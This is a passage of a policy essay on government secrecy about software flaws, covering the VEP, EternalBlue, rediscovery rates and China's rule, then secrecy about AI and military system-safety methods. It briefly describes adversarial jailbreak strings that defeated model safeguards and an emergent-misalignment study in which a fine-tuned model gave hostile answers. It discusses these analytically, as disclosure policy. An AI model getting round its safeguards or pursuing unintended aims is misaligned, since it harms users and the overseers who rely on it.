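The board includes the departments of Defense, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Treasury and Commerce, along with the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA and Cyber Command, which share a leader, also take part. The NSA still runs the secretariat, though it merged its defensive and spying directorates in 2016. Nobody on the board directly represents software companies, hospitals or the public, although several civilian departments have reason to care about them.

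The criteria fall into four groups. The first concerns defence and includes how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it, and whether users would install a patch. The second concerns the flaw's value for spying, police work or military operations, and whether the agency has alternatives. The third and fourth cover the government's relations with companies and with other countries.

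These criteria are sensible, but many of them are hard to apply. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that nobody has a reliable formula for the risk. Microsoft may know how many customers use a piece of code, she said, but other firms may have built the same code into medical devices or banking machines. The agency that wants to keep a flaw secret can usually describe the benefits much more precisely than anyone can describe the risk, because it has a list of targets.

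### Flaws the board never considers

An agency can leave a flaw out of the review if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a similar arrangement. In 2016, the FBI paid an outside company to unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. It gave a similar reason for leaving the flaw out of the review, saying that it hadn't bought the technical details and so had nothing to submit.

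This exemption weakens the process where it matters most, because it excludes some of the flaws that other people are most likely to have. Zero Day explains that a seller needs a non-disclosure agreement mainly when it plans to sell the same flaw to other customers. Agencies must still tell the board how many flaws they have excluded, and Congress's intelligence committees receive classified figures.

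The public gets much less information. In its one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, the latest year with public figures. Of these, 29 were new to the board, which had decided in earlier years to keep the other ten secret. The law also requires a count of the disclosed flaws that vendors patched, but the office said intelligence agencies don't collect it.

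Officials have long said that they disclose more than 90 percent of the flaws that go through the process. The board disclosed 29 of the new flaws it considered in 2023. If that was 90 percent of them, it considered about 32 and kept three secret. If it was half, it considered 58 and kept 29 secret. The published figures are consistent with either rate. The percentage also excludes exempt flaws, and a disclosure counts the same whether it comes within a week or after an agency has used the flaw for years.

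The default could also change, because only the reporting requirement is in law. A president can rewrite the rest, provided the administration tells the intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has studied the process for years, told Zero Day that the VEP let the White House "set the dial on how much they liked defense vs offense". He could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default.

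### EternalBlue

The 2017 charter followed the most damaging known loss of American hacking tools. One of these tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files and printers. It let an attacker take over a vulnerable machine without a password or anyone clicking on a link, so a malicious program could use it to copy itself from one computer to the next.

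The NSA reportedly used the tool for more than five years and collected a great deal of valuable intelligence with it. The agency kept it even though some employees worried that it was too dangerous.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. In January 2017 it advertised tools for attacking Windows. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14. One month later the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

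On May 12, 2017, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment to unlock them. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the trusts that run the National Health Service's hospitals and other services, forcing them to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. A British researcher slowed it almost to a halt by registering a web address he found in its code. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for the attack.

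NotPetya followed on June 27. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread from there to companies that did business in Ukraine. It looked like another demand for payment, but victims had no real way to recover their files. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion.

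Both attacks came after Microsoft had released the patch, so the victims' slowness to install it was partly to blame. NotPetya could also spread to patched computers by stealing passwords, so it would have done considerable damage even without EternalBlue. But the NSA's secrecy still mattered, because if Microsoft had learned of the flaw five years earlier, many victims would have had years to install the fix instead of two or three months.

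Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison conveys how serious the loss was, but it misses two differences. The NSA still had its own copy of EternalBlue, so it could have gone on using the tool and had a reason to keep quiet about the theft. A software maker can also largely disable a stolen tool by sending its customers an update, which a missile manufacturer can't do, so an agency that suspects a theft can limit the damage by telling the software's maker at once. Seven months passed between the Shadow Brokers' first appearance and Microsoft's patch, although the NSA may not have known at first which tools the group had.

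Dark Reading (2017) reported that technology experts had pressed for more transparency about how the government handled flaws, especially after the leak. The administration responded by publishing the charter, but it did not stop withholding flaws.

### How often others find the same flaw

If nobody else would ever find a flaw, keeping it secret would endanger the public only if someone stole or leaked it. The rediscovery rate, the share of secretly held flaws that someone else finds within a given time, is therefore central to the dispute. Two studies from 2017 give quite different estimates.

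Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 zero-day exploits in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that the data ran from 2002 to 2016, that the researchers did not name their supplier, and that more than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public. According to CyberScoop, Ablon and Bogart found that other people had discovered 0.87 percent of a given stockpile after 90 days, about 5.7 percent after one year and 40 percent after 14 years. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years before it became public.

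Herr and his colleagues used public and company records of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL. They counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw. Naked Security reported at the time that the first version of their study, published in July 2017, covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the rediscovery rate at 15 to 20 percent a year.

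Within days, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in that version in *What You See Is What You Get*. Google's automated testing system had filed many of the apparent duplicates in the Chrome data, and others were repeat reports from one person. The paper had also suggested that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-day vulnerabilities detected in use each year. They withdrew this claim because nobody outside the government knows which flaws the NSA holds.

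The corrected version, from October 2017, covers 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. Herr and colleagues found that a second party had reported 12.7 percent of them. The rate was 21.9 percent for Android, 14 percent for Firefox, 10.8 percent for Chrome and 3.5 percent for OpenSSL. The OpenSSL figure is probably too low because the project's records were poor. For example, Google and a Finnish company independently found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only the Google researcher.

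A simple formula shows what these rates imply for a government that keeps flaws for several years. Suppose it holds N flaws and other people find a fixed share r of the remaining secret ones each year. After one year a share of 1 − r is still secret, and after t years a share of (1 − r)^t. The number that others have found is therefore

N(1 − (1 − r)^t)

If others rediscover undisclosed flaws at a rate of 5.7 percent a year, they would find about 16 out of 100 in three years. The table shows the results for different rates, including the original estimates that Herr and colleagues later corrected.

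| Estimate | Yearly rate | Found after 1 year | After 3 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 5.7% | 6 | 16 | 34 |
| Herr and colleagues, corrected | 12.7% | 13 | 33 | 61 |
| Herr and colleagues, original low figure | 15% | 15 | 39 | 68 |
| Herr and colleagues, original high figure | 20% | 20 | 49 | 79 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android only | 21.9% | 22 | 52 | 82 |

The formula assumes that the rate stays constant, and neither study supports that. At a steady 5.7 percent a year, others would find 56 percent of RAND's flaws in 14 years, well above the 40 percent the researchers observed. In the Harvard data, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Several people probably find the easy flaws quickly, while the remaining flaws are harder to find. If so, the later columns of the table are too high, particularly for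 the Harvard rates.

But the Harvard researchers could count rediscoveries only until the software's maker released a patch, because people have little reason to report a flaw that is already public. Some of the apparent slowdown comes from this limit. If the flaws had stayed unpatched for seven years, as flaws a government keeps secret might, more people could have found them.

Each study's sample of flaws is also biased. The Harvard data came from ordinary bug reports, including flaws that an intelligence agency might consider too easy to find or too awkward to use. RAND's data came from a single supplier of working exploits, which is closer to what a government would keep, so its 5.7 percent is the better starting point for a stockpile. But that figure is probably too low, because the researchers could detect a rediscovery only when it became public. If Russian intelligence had found one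 of the flaws and kept it secret, RAND would have counted it as not rediscovered.

The rediscovery rate also doesn't measure harm. Many second finders are researchers who report the flaw, which protects the public and only deprives the government of a tool. The formula also treats each discovery as a separate event, but a thief can take a whole collection at once. Of the five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak, only one had already been found by someone else, according to Herr and colleagues. Even a very low rediscovery rate would not have protected the public from the other four.

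### Reasons to keep some flaws

Defenders of secrecy argue that if the United States reported every flaw it found, it would lose access to networks that provide valuable intelligence, while Russia and China would carry on as before. In FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), a government official said that the United States had already "given up some really exquisite capabilities" by disclosing flaws.

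Some flaws also put few other people at risk. A flaw in a radio that only one foreign army uses is an easy case. A harder case is a flaw that only the NSA can exploit in software that everyone uses, perhaps because exploiting it takes enormous computing power. Michael Hayden, the former NSA director, has described the test of whether only the NSA can exploit a flaw as "nobody but us". Applying the test requires knowing what rivals can do, now and for as long as the flaw remains secret, and a flaw no longer passes once someone steals the NSA's tool for exploiting it.

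Disclosure can also do harm. Attackers study patches to work out what they fix, then look for computers that don't have them. WannaCry spread through such computers. If owners take years to install a patch and nobody else was about to find the flaw, announcing it may expose them to more attacks, as Rescorla feared. This is a good reason to pay attention to how patches reach users, but a weaker reason to keep a flaw in Windows secret, since most users eventually install updates and secrecy leaves them with no patch to install.

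Police officers have another argument for keeping flaws secret. They sometimes want companies to build a way for investigators to read encrypted messages, which would create a new weakness in every phone, and breaking into one suspect's phone through an existing flaw is less dangerous. But investigators could report the flaw after using it, and they would often have some time to keep using it before most suspects installed the patch.

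These arguments justify keeping some flaws secret for a limited time, especially in products that few civilians use. They are much weaker for a flaw like the one EternalBlue exploited, which was present in an enormous number of computers and allowed an attack to spread by itself. Keeping that flaw secret for a few months for one important operation might have been defensible, but the NSA kept it for five years, relying on its own files staying secret and on other governments not finding the flaw in their own searches.

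### China's 2021 rule

Since September 1, 2021, China has required companies that make or sell network products there to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The rules also restrict publication before a patch is available and forbid sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

A civilian ministry runs the reporting system, and quick reports can help it protect Chinese networks. But the ministry shares them with other parts of the government, including bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Chinese spies may therefore learn of a flaw before a patch exists. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used program. The ministry that runs the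 reporting system then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not told the government promptly.

The VEP applies mainly to flaws that the US government finds, buys or receives from others. China's rule gives the state early knowledge of flaws that private companies discover, whether or not the companies want to help. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), the European Union also introduced a reporting duty in September 2026 that requires an initial warning within 24 hours. This duty is narrower than China's because it covers only flaws that attackers are already using. Even so, a government office that collects reports of unpatched flaws is an attractive target for thieves.

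American officials could treat China's rule as a reason to keep more flaws secret, so that the United States does not fall behind. But it is also a reason to keep fewer, because if Chinese intelligence sees many more flaws than it used to, it is more likely to know about any flaw the NSA is holding. RAND's data ended in 2016, five years before the rule, so its rediscovery rate may now be out of date. Healey and Daniel argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the growing number of flaws that AI finds also requires changes to the VEP.

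### What the domain label added

Governments would keep many of these secrets even if nobody had called cyberspace a domain. Intelligence services have long hidden weaknesses in communications equipment so that they could read other people's messages. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG from 1970, well before the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed cyberspace as a domain in 2004. The Swiss company sold weakened encryption machines to governments around the world, including some friendly ones. Telling the customers would have protected them but ended the spying, and the VEP board faces the same choice with software flaws.

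The history of the VEP also suggests that the secrecy came mainly from intelligence work. Several departments and agencies had already developed their own procedures for deciding what to do with flaws, according to the U.S. government's 2010 policy. The NSA continued its internal reviews during the years when other agencies ignored the common process. EternalBlue was an NSA tool, and the FBI's interest in breaking into phones is unrelated to military domains.

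Cyberspace's status as a military domain probably mattered more because it added a user of software flaws whose needs differ from a spy's. A spy can often choose when to enter a network and then stay there quietly. Cyber Command has to be ready to disable an enemy's system on the first day of a war, so it may need to hold exploits for many possible targets and leave most of them unused for years. The longer it holds a flaw, the more likely someone else is to find it. At RAND's rate, others would find about 6 of every 100 flaws within one year and 34 within seven. These figures are rough, but a force that keeps flaws for emergencies will generally expose the public for longer than one that uses them and then gives them up.

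The Pentagon wanted such weapons in the 1990s, when it spoke of "information warfare", and might have wanted them under any label. But the domain label helped justify a permanent combat command that now takes part in decisions about disclosure. Nobody outside the government can tell how often the command's participation has changed the result. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that the public doesn't know how many decisions "involve offensive agencies outvoting defensive agencies". If the government published the number of split votes each year, and how many were decided by Cyber Command's position, Congress could measure the military's influence without any particular flaw being revealed.

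## Secrecy around AI: test results, model weights and flaws found by AI

The VEP board decides whether to tell a software maker about an error, which the maker can usually fix. Much the same question arises when an AI model finds an error in a program such as Windows. But developers and armed forces also hold other sensitive information about AI, such as test results showing that a model could help someone build a weapon. Some of the problems this information describes have no known fix.

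### Five kinds of information

| Information | Who gains from secrecy | Who loses from it | Would disclosure speed up a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, and anyone a thief could harm | Outside researchers and small companies | No, because there is no fault to fix |
| Dangerous-capability results | Potential victims, if the results include instructions | People who need time to prepare defences | Sometimes, by prompting defences outside the model |
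| Jailbreaks | The model's users, until the developer blocks the method | Other developers whose models have the same weakness | Usually, though the fix may be partial |
| Alignment failures | The developer and its customers, who avoid embarrassment | Everyone who relies on similar models | Yes, but often slowly |
| Accident reports | The organisation at fault | Other users of the same system | Usually |

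Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. When thieves took EternalBlue, Microsoft could make the stolen copies largely useless by patching Windows. An AI developer has no similar way to make a stolen copy of its model useless. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for the weights of models that could do serious harm. Some companies publish their weights, and outside researchers learn a lot from them, but a company cannot undo the release.

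A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a network without human help. The score is usually much less sensitive than the record of how the model did it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software flaws, some in decades-old code. It distributed the model through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it publicly, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. Anthropic thereby warned defenders without giving every attacker the tool. An armed force has less freedom to do this, because if the Pentagon revealed that a model could break into one country's radar, that country would fix the radar. This is a good reason to hide what a model can do to a particular enemy system, but it doesn't justify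 hiding what any frontier model could do to a hospital.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. *Policy Pulse* describes one that took experts six hours to develop, and notes that such a flaw in a frontier model can affect hundreds of millions of people who use the model through other companies' products. The intake forms, severity scores and deadlines that companies use for software flaws do not suit jailbreaks well. Telling the developer privately is nearly always right, since the developer can add a filter or retrain the model, while immediate publication gives the method to everyone. Other developers may need the warning too. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues generated nearly meaningless strings of text that defeated the safeguards of freely downloadable models, many of which also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Companies blocked the published strings,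 but the researchers' program could produce more.

In an alignment failure, a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Jan Betley and colleagues reported an example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model then gave hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code. A Chinese model showed the same effect. Publishing the result gave attackers an idea for corrupting a model, but it also helped other researchers look for a remedy. About four months later, an OpenAI team reported that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the effect. If a military laboratory had discovered the effect first and classified it, the OpenAI team might have started much later.

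Accident reports cover failures in actual use. If a supply-planning model relies on an old file and sends ammunition to a port that closed a week earlier, other commands using the model need to know. An enemy would learn little from a report that left out the names and places. In October 2026 the NSA (2026) joined the Commerce Department's CAISI, by then renamed, and other agencies in advising organisations on how to manage AI incidents, but such advice does not oblige anyone to share a report.

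### Flaws without a patch

Some flaws in AI products are ordinary software flaws. In 2025 CAISI found a way to take control of computer sessions run by OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. The flaw was in the software around the model, and the usual rules of coordinated disclosure worked well.

A weakness in the model itself is harder to remove than a software error. A programmer can often trace a software error to a few lines of code, change them and check that the attack no longer works. A model's behaviour comes from training, and its developers usually can't identify which weights cause it. They can retrain the model on examples of the right behaviour, but it may still fail on cases that nobody thought to test.

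A disclosure deadline such as Project Zero's 90 days assumes that the maker can fix the flaw in about that time, so it would be a poor guide for a weakness in an AI model that may take years to understand. More organisations also need to be warned, because rival developers use similar data and methods and may have the same problem. The NSA could have disclosed the flaw behind EternalBlue by telling one company, but an agency that found a weakness in a common training method might have to tell a dozen, some of them in China.

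Armed forces would be tempted to keep secret the flaws they find in AI systems. If Pentagon researchers found a pattern of paint that made Chinese drones mistake a tank for a bus, they could paint American tanks with it and say nothing. But if American drones had learned to recognise vehicles in a similar way, the pattern could also hide Chinese tanks from them. Secrecy would be easier to justify if the researchers had first tested the pattern on American systems and corrected them. It would be much harder to justify if cars used the same technology and sometimes failed to recognise buses.

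### Testing behind closed doors

The US government tests frontier models partly in secret. In May 2026, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced that new agreements with developers support testing in classified environments (NIST, 2026). Developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure what the models can do rather than how often they refuse. Specialists from other parts of government can take part through a taskforce called TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Defense Department, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health among the taskforce's members.

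*Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, gave the NSA a larger role. The order presents AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As *Policy Pulse* explains, the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA run a classified benchmarking process, with advice from NIST and CAISI. Special arrangements apply to models whose hacking ability exceeds a level set by the benchmarks. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not create mandatory licensing.

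In practice the process may be less voluntary. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the NSA's oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If so, the NSA has helped create something close to a licensing system, but without the published rules, written reasons and appeals that normally come with one.

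In August the NSA's deputy director said he wanted access to all models, but he did not identify the companies he was talking to or say whether any had supplied an unreleased system. Defense One (2026) pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through its developer's own service, running a copy inside a government network, or using it to test the security of classified networks. The risks depend on the type of access. For example, a copy inside the NSA creates another place from which the weights could be stolen, while using the company's service lets the company see some of the agency's queries.

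There are good reasons to keep parts of these tests secret. To check properly whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, evaluators have to write questions and reference answers that nobody should publish. Public test questions also end up in training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. A company may also be more willing to give evaluators a model without safeguards if it knows that rivals won't see the results.

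None of this requires secrecy about who ran a test, what it measured in general terms, or whether the developer changed the model afterward. Outsiders need this information to tell a serious test from a superficial one. Herr and his colleagues had to correct their first estimate of the rediscovery rate within days of publishing it. A classified study with the same mistakes could have guided policy for years. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that few people would object to the order's cybersecurity measures on their own, but criticises the order for doing so little for public accountability.

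Governments can publish more than they do under the classified process. *Policy Pulse* reported that two government AI institutes released evaluations of frontier models within about four weeks in spring 2026. Those evaluations gave outsiders specific findings to dispute.

### What secrecy cost in space

The US military has already had to loosen secrecy about space because it was hurting its own forces. Many early American military satellites were for spying, and the government did not acknowledge the agency that ran them until 1992. Officials kept later space programmes secret too, and put many of them in special access programmes, which only people on an approved list may know about, whatever their clearance. An officer planning a campaign could therefore be unaware of a satellite system that would have helped. General John Hyten, when he was vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also complained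 that secret weapons do not deter an enemy who has never heard of them.

In January 2024 John Plumb, the Pentagon's top space policy official, announced that Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks had signed a new classification policy for space. The new policy, which replaced one about 20 years old, allowed officials to move information out of special access programmes to lower levels of classification. Plumb expected this to help US forces and, in time, allies.

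The new policy did not make the programmes public. A similar reform for military AI would prevent some accidents by letting an Army drone unit learn about a fault that the Navy had found, but it would not help a university or a hospital that used a related model. The space case still shows that an institution can keep restrictions long after the original reason for them has faded, and that its own members may be among the first to be harmed.

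### HAWK and the falling price of discovery

AI also affects the older dispute about software flaws, because it makes them easier to find. One of the best-documented examples involves HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Computers use such schemes to check, for instance, that an update really comes from Microsoft. NIST was considering HAWK as a standard that would resist attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

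HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that someone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but they did not know whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that Mythos Preview found one. The symmetry reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but users would have needed keys twice as long to get the security the designers had promised.

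The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in lattices and mostly advised the model on managing the project. Several AI agents worked together, and one dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another showed how to use it.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June 2026, gave advance copies of its findings to the US government and industry partners, and published them in July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Disclosure was an easy choice because nobody was using HAWK yet. Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model broke encryption that people already relied on, but did not answer the question.

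On December 2, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said that AI companies had found weaknesses affecting some encryption now in use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *NSA, CISA and ONCD say AI firms disclosed crypto findings* (2026). The agencies saw no immediate, widespread danger, but the NSA urged owners of classified and military networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. Constantin reports that the companies had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power.

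Replacing encryption takes years, so publishing the details of an attack immediately could expose people who can't yet protect themselves. Keeping the attack completely secret would give them no reason to start replacing their encryption. Warning the public while withholding the method is a reasonable compromise, but it requires trust in the NSA, whose job includes both protecting American communications and reading other people's.

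### PHP and independent discovery

HAWK shows that discovering new flaws has become easier. For a government that keeps flaws secret, the more important question is whether somebody else will find the same ones. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by more than 70 percent of websites by some estimates, are better evidence on that.

*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside audit had raised one of the flaws in 2024. Work on a fix stalled because PHP's developers could not agree on one that would not break other software, and nobody had shown how an attacker could use the flaw to run commands on a server. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif sent the developers a report that made the danger clear. Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during an audit that OpenAI funded. Google's security company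 Wiz found both flaws independently a few weeks later, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and another company, Trail of Bits, also found them during audits (Greig, 2026).

The companies tried to keep the flaws quiet until patches were ready, because AI can now produce working attacks quickly. Krazit writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026) that they "almost pulled it off". But Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, rumours spread on social media, and one company released the fix early, which let attackers study the fix. PHP's developers issued the patches on October 21, a day ahead of schedule.

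Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attempt came about two days before Greig's date for the first rumours. Either the attacker had found a flaw without help or someone had leaked the information privately. Both would be a problem for an agency hoping to keep the flaw secret.

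PHP is a single case, famous partly because so many people found the flaws. The searches were also not fully independent. Calif and Wiz both used GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, and OpenAI was encouraging people to examine PHP. Calif said its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model. But it also said it had used only generally available models and no special tools, so an intelligence agency or a well-organised criminal group could probably have done something similar.

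### Does machine discovery weaken the case for secrecy?

At RAND's rate, others rediscover 5.7 percent of secret flaws each year. If AI made people search five times as hard in the same places, one year of searching would equal five years at the old pace. By a rough calculation, the yearly rediscovery rate would then rise to about 25 percent (1 − 0.943^5). With ten times as much searching, it would rise to about 44 percent.

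The rediscovery rate would rise less if the extra searching went into new programs or found different flaws. Many flaws seem to remain. On November 19, PHP's developers patched 17 more, seven of them critical. *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities* (Bar, 2026) notes that October's defences did not stop all of the new attacks. If a program has hundreds of serious flaws, two AI systems could each find twenty and have few in common. But systems built on the same model may try the same ideas in the same order, and so be more likely to find the same flaws. Nobody has yet published a rediscovery rate that would settle the matter.

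An analysis by the company VulnCheck, reported in CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*, found that flaws discovered by AI were no more or less likely to be exploited than others in the first half of 2026. In September, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Both findings could be true if attackers are moving faster against every kind of flaw. In June, Google (2026) told a House hearing that a criminal had used AI to develop an exploit for a zero-day vulnerability.

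AI also reduces what the government loses by disclosing flaws. If the NSA can replace a lost exploit in a few days, it gives up much less by reporting the old one. Defenders of secrecy could reply that a public patch still exposes people who don't install it. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive October's fix, and older versions no longer get updates.

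On balance, AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret in widely used software, because the secrecy is less likely to last and the tools that exploit the flaws are easier to replace. It weakens the case much less for a radio that only one foreign army uses, since few other people will spend money searching it for flaws.

### An equities process for AI

The government's main response to the growing number of flaws is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse set up under Trump's June order. According to FDD (2026), organisations were finding flaws faster than they could check, report and patch them. Gold Eagle asks AI developers, security companies and operators of critical systems to share what they find, so that they can avoid duplicate work and fix the worst flaws first. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the aim is to fix flaws confidentially before attackers learn of them. Experts interviewed for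 *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, though the programme could still help organisations decide what to patch first.

The Defense Department runs Gold Eagle jointly with the Treasury and Homeland Security. It also oversees the NSA and Cyber Command, both of which use undisclosed software flaws. A company that reports an unpatched flaw therefore needs to know whether military hackers will see it. Gold Eagle is voluntary, unlike China's 2021 reporting rule, so companies that do not get a convincing answer can stay away. A written ban on offensive use of the reports would be the clearest answer.

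Private organisations are also changing how they disclose flaws. OpenAI's plan for flaws found by AI lets a program's maintainers decide who is told first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). Google's Project Zero will cut its disclosure period to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). The VEP's review of flaws the government has kept secret looks slow by comparison, since it happens only once a year.

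Several proposals would go further. Like Healey and Daniel, the security company Rapid7 wants changes to the VEP. It also wants AI developers to disclose their models' abilities in a standard form. These ideas mostly concern flaws that AI finds in other software. The closest thing to a full proposal for flaws in AI itself is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. They recommend standard reports, legal protection for outside researchers who act in good faith, and a way to send each report to every developer it may affect.

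That last idea would be useful inside government too. The VEP board mostly decides whether to tell the maker about a flaw, but an equities board for AI would more often have to decide whom to tell. Reports of jailbreaks should usually go to every affected developer before the public, while accident reports should go to all users of the system. Alignment failures should normally be made public, unless the report would show readers how to cause one. Weights should stay with the developer if their theft could do serious harm, and the board would have no reason to discuss them.

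Military weaknesses, such as the paint pattern that fools drones, would be the hardest cases. The board could allow a short period of secrecy if the Pentagon first showed that American and civilian systems did not share the weakness. The Pentagon would need to repeat that check whenever an important new model entered service, because a weakness found only in enemy drones this spring could be in American ones by autumn.

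## What safety means inside a military institution

Military engineers use a method called system safety, in which they identify a system's hazards, estimate the risk from each and reduce it before anyone uses the system. They routinely repeat safety checks when equipment changes. Researchers at AI companies usually use "safety" to mean that a model pursues the aims its developers intended and refuses to help people do serious harm. A system can be safe in one sense and dangerous in the other. For example, a targeting program could pursue the aims its developers intended and still send a missile to the wrong building because its records were ten years old.

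### Four steps and a signature

The Pentagon sets out its system safety method in MIL-STD-882E, a standard published in May 2012. *System Safety*, a page on the defence purchasing reference site AcqNotes, divides the process into eight elements, starting with a written plan. A companion page, *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, adds that the hazards of AI and autonomous weapons must go through the same process. Most of the work happens in four steps.

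Engineers working on an attack drone that searches roads for military trucks, for example, first list everything that could go wrong with its hardware, its software and the connections between them, including what the operator sees on the screen. One hazard is that the software mistakes a farm truck for a military one and the drone attacks it.

Next they rate the hazard's severity and likelihood. Anything that could kill a person is "catastrophic", the highest of four severity categories. For likelihood, suppose tests show that the software misidentifies one farm truck in 1,000, and that a typical flight passes five of them. The chance of at least one mistake on a flight is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 1 in 200. The drone destroys itself when it attacks, so one flight is its whole working life, and a 1 in 200 chance over an item's life counts as "occasional". The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*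 combines the two ratings in a table:

| Likelihood over the item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
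| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The farm-truck hazard is therefore a high risk, and the third step is to reduce it. Engineers must try to remove a hazard through design before relying on a safety device, and try a safety device before relying on warnings and training. They could keep the drone away from farming areas. If commanders need it there, the engineers could add a heat sensor and let the drone attack only when both the sensor and the camera classify the target as military. Suppose the heat sensor mistakes one farm truck in 50 for a military one. If its mistakes are independent of the camera's, both will be wrong about one truck in 50,000, or on about one flight in 10,000. The likelihood falls to "remote" and the risk to "serious".

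Finally, a named official accepts the risk that remains. Under the Pentagon's purchasing rules, high risks need approval from a service's top acquisition executive, serious risks need approval from the executive who oversees a group of programmes, and the programme manager can accept anything lower. A representative of the units that will use the drone must also agree to high and serious risks.

The signature matters because it makes an official accept responsibility for the expected mistakes. If the military plans to fly 20,000 of these drones past farm trucks, it should expect about two mistaken attacks. The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the two sensors fail independently. A farm truck with a hot engine and a green tarpaulin might fool both, and engineers would find out only if they tested with such trucks.

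The method works well for machine failures that people can picture. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* describes a recent US Navy test in which a rogue drone boat capsized a tugboat. Engineers can list "boat ignores the stop command" as a hazard, fit an independent cut-off switch and check that it works.

### What the method misses in a general-purpose model

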